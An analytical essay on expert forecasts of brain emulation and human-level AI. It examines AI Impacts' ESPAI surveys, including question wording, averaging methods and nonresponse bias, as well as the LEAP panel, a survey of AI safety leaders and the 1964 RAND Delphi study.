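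Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (September 2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and partners. The map covers 166,700 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

Six months earlier, the company Eon Systems had connected a model of a fly's 139,255 brain neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The connections between neurons don't change with experience, so the simulated fly can't form memories. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating a species includes learning, so the model doesn't meet it, and it is even further from emulating an individual fly. But it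 shows that wiring alone can account for some instinctive behaviour.

Researchers also lack the recordings to check such models. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found that nobody had recorded every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. In Sandberg's simulation, by contrast, computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs. Both could be right, because emulating a human brain takes vastly more computing power than emulating a worm's.

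A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse's whole brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that checking the software's tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. The total comes to $100–300 per neuron. At the lower price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost almost $9 trillion.

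The checking makes up more than 95% of the cost, so software that traces fibres with fewer mistakes could make a map far cheaper. The 2025 summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map down to $86 billion. To get there, the cost would have to fall a hundredfold within seven years of Wellcome's estimate. The $86 billion would also pay only for the map, and the worm's map has existed for forty years without leading to an emulation.

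Some projects aim to model the human brain without mapping every connection. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on brain data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts that it would be useful or feasible. Such a model might predict a brain's activity well without copying the parts that produce it, which Sandberg and Bostrom would call a simulation rather than an emulation.

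### What doctors think about revival

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports a later survey of 334 American doctors on Sermo, an online platform for medical workers. In the survey's scenario, an elderly patient has a cardiac arrest, technicians preserve the patient within minutes, and tests show that the brain is intact down to its synapses. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that enough of the information behind memory and personality survives that revival "may be technologically possible", however far in the future.

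This result is not directly comparable with the neuroscientists' 40%, because the questions were different. The doctors considered the revival of a patient by any method, while the neuroscientists considered a computer model that behaves like the original. The 25.5% is also not the doctors' estimate of the chance that revival will happen, since they were asked only whether it "may be" possible. They gave no dates, so the result is not evidence about whether emulation will happen within a century.

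Recruitment was also weaker. The invitation's title mentioned preservation after death, which could have attracted people with strong views, and nobody knows how many doctors saw and ignored it. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, either because the evidence persuaded them or because people who already liked the idea had read more about it. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* reported a median of 72% for neurosurgeons, but the published paper gives medians of roughly 20–30% for all specialties.

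### Behaviour, consciousness and identity

In the survey, an emulation meant a digital brain that copies the original's internal workings so closely that nobody could tell their responses apart. It did not have to be conscious, so a neuroscientist could expect one by 2125 and also believe that it would feel nothing.

Some of the doctors raised this problem in their comments. One wrote that nobody understands how consciousness works, and that "It's very difficult to restore something we don't understand". Sandberg and Bostrom's approach is meant to avoid this, because copying all the parts correctly might reproduce consciousness even if nobody could explain it. Surgeons already restore consciousness without understanding it when they rewarm a cooled patient, but they do so in the patient's own brain. An emulation would work only if a computer can have the same experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom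 thought a convincing emulation would be good evidence that it can, but an accurate emulation of a conscious person would claim to be conscious whether or not it was.

Researchers also disagree about whether the original person would survive. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, argue that long-term memory and personality depend on the information in the brain's structure, and that brain activity can stop and restart. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), also by researchers who work on preservation, calls it unresolved whether structure alone would preserve memory, let alone identity.

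Even an emulation with perfect memories might not be the same person as the original, because people can copy software. If a laboratory ran two emulations of the same woman, both would remember her childhood and believe they were her. They would soon have different experiences and become different people, so they couldn't both be her. She might be satisfied with either if she cared only that her memories and personality continued, but if she hoped to wake up in the computer herself, no scan of her brain could show whether she would.

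## How much do wording and averaging change the answer?

The neuroscientists who gave 2125 as the date for emulating a human brain chose that year from a short list, and a different list might have produced a different date. We can't tell from their survey how much this mattered. AI Impacts has tested such effects among AI researchers by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In its 2023 survey, the ESPAI, the year by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do all human work was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about jobs. The date also changed with the form of answer researchers were asked to give.

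### Every task or every job

In that survey, 1,714 people forecast HLMI, which covers every task. Another 774 forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. These are the 50% dates from all three surveys for which Grace and colleagues report both:

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every job (FAOL) | Gap |
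|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two forecasts are in the wrong order. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because some tasks are not part of anybody's job. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent contradicted themselves, but the two groups can't both be right.

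Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. The questions that came before FAOL may have led respondents to give later dates. Respondents first forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave dates for that too. Someone who has just given 2150 for psychotherapists is unlikely to give 2060 for all jobs. The people who forecast HLMI were not asked these questions, and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones.

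If that is the explanation, the later date may reflect more careful thought. But thinking hard about the most difficult job they can imagine might also make people too pessimistic. AI Impacts could test whether the job questions cause the gap by asking some respondents those questions before the HLMI question.

The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. Wars or economic collapse could therefore delay FAOL but not HLMI. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. Among people asked for probabilities, the average chance within 20 years was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. For disruption alone to explain that difference, it would have to prevent full automation in about two-thirds of the futures in which automation would otherwise have happened by 2043, and few AI researchers can have expected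 that much disruption.

An earlier version of the paper mentioned two more possibilities, which Bouchard (2025) quotes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Despite being told to consider only feasibility, they may also take the automation of a job to mean that employers have actually replaced the workers. The name "full automation of labour" sounds more like an economic event than a technical milestone.

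The survey contains a third, indirect forecast. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because the slowest area would determine when machines could do everything, and the median area is a poor guide to the slowest.

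### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents named the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. Each person kept the same form throughout the survey. Adamczewski lists the raw answers, before any curve-fitting, and these are the medians for HLMI:

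| Form of the question | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a year | 10% chance in 5 years | 50% chance in 20 years | 90% chance in 50 years |
| Give a probability | 10% chance within 10 years | 30% chance within 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

Both rows are about the same machine, and respondents were randomly assigned to one form of the question. But the median person who named a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median person who gave probabilities put only 30% on the same 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The 10% points also differ by a factor of two, at 5 and 10 years. The ratio is the same after fitting and averaging the curves, which puts the 50% point 17 years away (2040) for people who named years and 34 years away (2057) for people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

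The same thing happens with narrower milestones. When people estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When people instead named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski explains why the form of the question matters so much. Perhaps the years in the question act as a hint. People who see "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume the organisers consider these dates sensible and spread their probabilities across them, while people who have to name a year get no such hint and may start from the present. Whatever the cause, many respondents can't have been reporting a settled forecast, or the form would have made little difference.

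For jobs, the raw answers are much later in both forms. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years away. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. Here the two forms agree better at the low end, since the median answer for a 10% chance among people who named years was 40 years.

The format in which people give a probability can matter even more than this. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Connacher Murphy, who works on the Institute's surveys, replied that this reflects a special difficulty in measuring very low probabilities.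 That seems fair, and the 50% dates for AI are probably much less sensitive to format, but changing the probabilities by a factor of two is enough to move those dates by decades.

### From three answers to one curve

Fitting a curve to each person's three answers lets AI Impacts combine people who were asked about different years. In the gamma distribution that it uses, the chance of the milestone arriving around time *t* is proportional to

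*t*^(*k* − 1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

The number *k* controls the shape of the curve, and *θ* stretches it over time. Adding up these chances from the present to a given year gives the probability that the machine is feasible by then. A computer tries different pairs of *k* and *θ* and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the curve and the person's answers at the three points.

A respondent whose answers equalled the three medians for HLMI would give it a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 years, the curve gives about 10%, 50% and 88% at those times, which is close enough.

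Other people's answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The curve cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. This can happen because the method measures error in percentage points, so a miss of ten points counts no more here than it would in turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

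He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones he designed to pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Other standard curves and a different measure of error also made little difference. The gamma curves' poor fit makes them a bad choice for studying individual respondents, but it is not the reason for the 2047 date.

### Averaging people who disagree

The next step is to combine the curves, and this matters more. Averaging the years that people named would give absurd dates: for a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 50 years and the average was about 457,000 years. AI Impacts therefore averages everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median probability. Here are both methods with three invented respondents:

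| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2080 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 70% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Jonas | 10% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Kemi | 1% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Mean | 27% | 45% | 61% | 69% |
| Median | 10% | 40% | 80% | 95% |

With straight lines between the points, the mean passes 50% in 2066 and the median in 2065, so reporting only the 50% date would make the two methods look interchangeable. But the mean gives a 27% chance by 2040, nearly three times the median's figure, and is still below 80% in 2100. Iris's forecast raises the mean in the early years, and Kemi's lowers it in the later ones. The median matches Jonas's forecast, which is always in the middle, and makes the group seem much more certain than it is.

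The median also ignores how far the other two forecasts are from the middle one. If Kemi changed her forecast for 2060 to 35%, the mean for that year would rise from 45% to 55%, but the median would stay at 40%. Ignoring that distance helps if Kemi just typed in a careless number, but it loses information if she had good reason for her forecast.

Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and all four named jobs. The median starts below the mean and later rises above it. The difference is largest for FAOL, where some forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and others near certainty, so no single curve can represent both groups.

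Some statisticians recommend a third method, which uses odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). It combines two people's answers by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. This gives more weight to very confident answers. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to about 5%. With odds, the same change lowers the result from 3.2% to 1%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the combined result 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could use the method only by moving extreme answers towards the middle. He found that if every answer below 10% is treated as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%, the odds method gives roughly the same result as the ordinary average. He considers that a lot of information to lose, since half of the respondents had to name years for probabilities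 of 10% and 90%.

### Adamczewski's alternative

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are two versions of one question, and that the survey should have one headline. He gave the two sets of answers equal weight, fitted his flexible curves and took the median:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Jobs only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
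| Tasks and jobs together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 for jobs comes from his own calculation, and Grace and colleagues published 2116.

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the jobs answers. Drawing straight lines between the dates in each of the first two rows and averaging the results gives a curve that passes 50% in about 2080, so using the median makes the date slightly earlier. The median has a much bigger effect on the 80% date. Adamczewski's curve reaches 80% in 2103, while the average of the first two rows would still be only 65% in 2110.

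He has very high confidence that charts should show the spread of opinion, high confidence in the flexible curves and moderate confidence in merging the two questions, but "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose the median only for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years. The narrow range from 2048 to 2103 therefore depends heavily on using the median, the choice he is least confident in.

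There is a decent case for merging. Adamczewski found that seven of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both, so publishing the dates side by side hasn't stopped people from quoting the earlier one alone. AI Impacts already merges answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities, though the two groups' dates also differ by a factor of two.

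The objection to averaging is that the gap may come from a misunderstanding. If the people asked about jobs were thinking of adoption, they answered a different question, and including their answers makes the result worse. If the people asked about tasks forgot the hard ones, the later date is closer to what researchers would say on reflection. In both cases, 2073 combines a good answer with a bad one. Until someone finds the cause of the gap, it seems better to give both dates and say that they conflict.

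Adamczewski also recommends, more persuasively, that short summaries give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and that longer ones also show how much people disagree. By his figures, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### Asking what other people will say

Some surveys ask experts to predict experts' opinions. In the first round of LEAP, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the rapid one, AI outdoes any software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists forecast what percentage of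 the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

The experts' average forecast was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In November 2025 the Institute reported these shares as probabilities, and Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

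A pseudonymous writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She also thinks that "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose it is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

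The survey, however, asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid". If she expects that share to be 90% in the first case and 20% in the second, her best answer is the weighted average, again about 36%, because the Institute scores answers by squared error, which penalises big misses heavily. If it scored by the plain size of the miss, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Under either scoring method, she still believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

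The weighted average is the probability that a panellist picked at random will choose "rapid". It equals the chance of rapid progress only if every panellist chooses "rapid" when progress is rapid and not otherwise, or if their mistakes cancel out.

Very few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others gave the share they were asked for, so the published 23% may be a mixture of the two.

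The Institute chose this design because a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored objectively when people in 2030 may still disagree about whether it happened. Counting the panel's votes avoids that problem, so the Institute can reward accuracy and later compare groups. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, argued that the method also helps with stubborn experts, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict how colleagues will vote. Karger added that this question had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several kinds of evidence.

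titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, but wanted the survey to ask for people's own probabilities as well. This would solve most of the problem at the cost of one more question. As things stand, a panellist who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will vote more or less at random.

Since early December 2025, the Institute's report has instead stated that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how respondents understood the question when they answered it.

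Bouchard also objected that panellists could not choose "none of these" and that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, which might have raised their expectations. Murphy replied that anyone who expected less could choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. If so, the answers also depend on what people think AI can do today. Murphy agreed that the report should have kept the words "best matching" in reporting the results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a later Forecasting Research Institute study with similar scenarios, includes such a qualifier. It reports that economists gave a 14% chance that the rapid scenario would "most closely match" the world in 2030.

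The problem affects LEAP's AGI forecast less, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a probability for this forecast, although that probability is still about what the panel will agree on.

### What holds up under every version

The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is well supported. It appears for both tasks and jobs, and among people who named years it is unlikely to be due to chance in either case. Even the more cautious half in 2023, who gave probabilities, put HLMI 34 years away, less than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for both halves together in 2022. Since AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical, any bias in the wording should affect both years about equally and mostly cancel out when they are compared.

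The wide disagreement is also present in the raw answers. Among people who gave probabilities for HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

The forecasts don't give a single 50% date or a simple answer about the next hundred years. The original method gives an 80% chance by 2110 for tasks, but reaches 50% for jobs only in 2116. The 2116 date combines answers to both forms of the question. People who gave probabilities tended to give later forecasts, so their answers alone would put the 50% date after 2116, and quite possibly more than a century after the survey. On average, they gave only a 25% chance for the first 50 years.

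## Who answers these surveys, and whom do they represent?

About 85% of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey, the ESPAI, did not answer. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the survey's 2047 date for HLMI misrepresents the field. Selective replying could plausibly have moved that date by a decade or so, but probably not much more. It is harder to tell whether AI researchers are the right people to ask.

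### Who replied in 2023

Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The organisers first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the organisers then offered everyone $50. They kept the topic vague in the invitation and sent at least four reminders.

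The organisers compared public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, and authors with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, so only about one in ten of these authors took part. The sample therefore has too many academics and too few prominent researchers.

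Only 7.6% of the survey's respondents said they had already thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had given HLMI a 100% chance by 2047, removing them would lower the average for that year only from 50% to about 46%. A small group of enthusiasts therefore can't have produced the 2047 date.

But "a great deal" was the highest available answer. On a similar question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose it. The next answer down, "a lot", meant having thought enough to have one's own views. In all, 1,113 people chose one of these two answers, and 621 said they had thought about the subject little or very little. Many respondents therefore had an opinion before they began the survey, though most had not thought about the subject a great deal.

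None of these checks measures what non-respondents think. Two academics of the same age in the same country can disagree completely about AI, and if the more excited one is more likely to reply, comparing their public profiles won't reveal that bias.

### How far the missing answers could move the date

The HLMI forecast is an average of individual probabilities, so the effect of the missing answers is easy to calculate:

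whole field = 15% × respondents' average + 85% × non-respondents' average

Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Based on the 15% response rate alone, the average for the whole field could be anywhere from 7.5%, if every non-respondent would have answered 0%, to 92.5%, if every one would have answered 100%.

Smaller differences are more realistic. If non-respondents would have given probabilities ten percentage points lower at every date, the field's average for 2047 would be 41.5%. It would reach 50% when the respondents' average reached 58.5%, which happens in about 2065 on a straight line between the survey's 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The real curve isn't straight, so 2065 is probably somewhat too late. If non-respondents would have given probabilities ten points higher, the same method puts the field's 50% date in about 2042. This shift is much smaller because the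 forecast rises more slowly after 2047 than before it.

Selective replying could produce a gap like this. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, enthusiasts give HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 and doubters give it 20%. In each row of the table, 75 people from each camp reply, so the survey average is 50%.

| Enthusiasts' likelihood of replying | Enthusiasts in the field | Doubters in the field | Average of all 1,000 |
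|---|---|---|---|
| Same as doubters' | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1.5 times doubters' | 400 | 600 | 44% |
| 3 times doubters' | 250 | 750 | 35% |

One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did a similar calculation for the survey's question about human extinction. The commenter thought a threefold difference implausible, because the invitation hardly hinted at the subject and the largest differences between demographic groups were only about 1.5-fold. That is a good argument, and it makes 44% a more reasonable worst case than 35%. But a six-point gap that persisted at later dates would still move the 50% date to about 2060.

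The change between surveys is more reliable than the results of either survey alone. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and if the same kinds of people replied both times, comparing the results should mostly cancel out the bias.

### The critics and Grace's reply

Another commenter on the same post thought the response rate was too low to learn much from the survey about what AI researchers believe. Some leading medical journals want response rates of at least 60%, and the commenter argued that bias was especially likely with such a loaded topic. They suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100, but the organisers had already tried paying $100, and if anything it lowered the response rate.

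Grace answered the critics in October 2025 in a post for AI Impacts. An analysis of 199 surveys had found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected when organisers invite more than 20,000 people. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited AI researchers in a similar way, had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that a 15% response rate is normal, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

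Her figures on dropouts are more useful. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the later questions. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They were only about 3% of non-respondents, so most people who didn't reply never saw that year's questions.

Some researchers did refuse because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined after reading them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required him to assume HLMI would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because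 she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her for more work. She suspected that more junior people, who get less email, would be more likely to reply, and the comparison of citation counts supports this. She also pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics.

Refusals like Dietterich's could make the HLMI date too early, since people who doubt that HLMI will ever exist would presumably give late dates. Nobody knows how common such refusals are. In 2024 the organisers asked those who declined the survey to give their reasons, and only twelve did. Two of them mentioned unwelcome consequences of this kind of research, such as helping campaigns to slow down AI.

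Critics also point to AI Impacts' funders, some of which promote effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the risk of human extinction from AI. Grace replied that money for such work is easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone. The organisers paid much of the survey's funding to respondents to reduce bias. The funders' interests could more easily have influenced the choice of questions than who answered them.

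Grace's best evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as all respondents. People who had thought about them a lot or a great deal gave 9%, but the overall median doesn't depend on them. This is a strong reply on extinction, but she doesn't give the same comparison for HLMI dates. She concedes that such bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to measure it.

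### Region, seniority and employer

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others did. In all three ESPAI surveys, they also gave earlier dates than respondents who had studied in North America. Grace and colleagues don't explain why.

Correcting for Asia's lower response rate would hardly change the result. People who studied there made up about 39% of the respondents in the regional comparison, but they responded at 84% of the base rate, so their true share would be about 46%. Because they expect HLMI 11 years earlier, adding those seven percentage points would move the average date less than a year earlier, which is the opposite of the bias critics suspect.

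Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecasts. This suggests that the shortage of prominent researchers had little effect on the results, but each group compared had only 36 to 65 people. Opinions varied so widely that a difference of several years could easily go undetected in groups that small. The organisers don't give separate HLMI dates for industry and academia, but the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% in both groups.

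### A group that chose itself

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, shows how much more a strongly selected group can differ. It covers 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on threats to humanity's survival and who agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Like the ESPAI, the survey asked about feasibility, not adoption.

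| | AI safety leaders, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median year for a 25% chance | 2030 (48 people answered) |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2033 |
| Middle half of the 50% dates | 2031–2036 |
| Earliest and latest 50% dates | 2027 and 2045 |

All 59 safety leaders gave a 50% date earlier than the ESPAI's 2047. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since the last tenth of jobs could take much longer to automate than the rest, and part comes from the rapid progress in AI after 2023. Neither explains why the safety leaders' dates were also earlier than the LEAP panel's median of 2050, which itself assumes that AGI arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel only two or three months after the safety leaders were surveyed. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, while some of the safety leaders said that including it had made their dates later.

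*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* warns that its group is self-selected and probably leans towards people who already think the risks deserve full-time work. The warning is about estimates of risk, but titotal, who had criticised LEAP's scenario question, argued in a comment that it also applies to dates, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Another commenter complained that the organisers had chosen invitees partly for their beliefs and had given them influential essays to read. An organiser agreed that the group was selected this way, as one would expect at such an event, but thought the essays had less influence.

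The narrow range of the group's dates is weak evidence that they are right, because people with very different expectations were unlikely to be at the meeting. Half of the group's answers fall within a five-year span, whereas one commenter read the ESPAI's chart as showing that the middle half of researchers' dates ran from about 2045 to after 2120.

A milder form of the same selection may affect AI research as a whole. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so AI researchers would tend to give early dates even if all of them answered the survey. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, also by AI Impacts, gives median dates for human-level AI from public predictions made since 2000: 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers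 nor futurists, though the last figure comes from only about six predictions. People who work on AI may also have good reasons, based on what they know, to expect it sooner, and a higher response rate couldn't separate this explanation from selection.

### What counts as expertise

To predict when HLMI will arrive, a forecaster has to know what current AI can't do, how quickly researchers might fix that, how much money and computing power they will have, and what every human job involves. AI researchers are experts mainly on the first two. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than forecasting. A researcher may know what today's systems lack and still be poor at predicting when HLMI will arrive, which would help explain why researchers' answers vary so much with the wording of the question.

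Their answers about jobs suggest another limitation. Asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents named computing and mathematical jobs most often, 91 times, and healthcare jobs 56 times. Everyone in this part of the survey also gave dates for four specific occupations, and they expected their own, AI researcher, to be automated last, after surgeon. They may be right, but people tend to know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's work.

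Most of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Such a result is good evidence of general forecasting skill, but not of knowledge about AI.

AI researchers are not the obvious experts on molecular assemblers or mind uploading. Whether an assembler can work depends mainly on chemistry and the physics of surfaces. Brain emulation depends on neuroscience, but also on microscopes and the price of computing, and a memory researcher may know no more about those than any other scientist. Even a perfectly representative survey of neuroscientists would therefore give better evidence on what a scan must capture than on when scanning will be affordable.

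### Incentives

Money and prestige can push forecasts towards early dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that leaders of the main AI companies predicted human-level AI by 2026–2029, well before the LEAP experts expect it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that these leaders want to promote their work and raise funding, and that people who doubt AI are unlikely to run such companies. But the leaders also see the next generation of systems before anyone else, so their forecasts shouldn't be ignored.

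Some of Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviewees suspected that fear of ridicule can push the other way, especially among academics. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) describes an online debate that has turned tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer" or "accelerationist". Someone who privately expects superhuman AI in ten years may not want to say so in public.

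Both pressures should be weaker in the ESPAI, because AI Impacts keeps the answers anonymous, so respondents can't win funding or damage their reputations through their answers. But most of the evidence about molecular assemblers comes from named people with a stake in the outcome, such as Drexler and Smalley.

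## How accurate were earlier long-range expert forecasts?

Expert forecasts from the 1960s tended to be too early and much too confident. Fewer than half of the technologies on the best-known list of those expected by 2000 arrived on time, though the forecasts about computers and communications were far more accurate. Computer scientists who were polled about AI were more cautious than the individuals who made the famous predictions, and some of the poll answers still can't be checked.

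### The RAND panels of 1964

In June 1963 RAND began an early Delphi survey that looked up to fifty years ahead. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes its six panels, which covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The experts never met as a group, so good speakers or famous members couldn't sway the rest.

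In the first round, members of the science panel listed inventions they considered urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the organisers reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second, members divided 100% among several periods for each item, according to how likely they thought it was to arrive in each period. The organisers calculated the year by which each member gave the item an even chance of arriving, then the panel's median year and the range covering the middle half of its answers. In the third round, they reported where opinion stood and asked members with unusual dates to explain them. In the fourth, they shared some of these explanations and invited everyone to answer again.

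Answers could change a lot during the process. Within a few months, the median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. But the organisers reworded the item during that time and the panel's membership kept changing, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from persuasion.

The automation panel's item on machine intelligence changed even more, and the panel reached agreement partly because the question became easier. At first the item was about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". The organisers replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median forecast was 1995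 after the first change and 1990 after the second.

| Forecast | Median date | Middle half of dates | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Achieved in 1969 |
| Controlled nuclear fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Missed |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Not achieved |
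| The same link (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never | Not achieved |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | 1997–never | Open |

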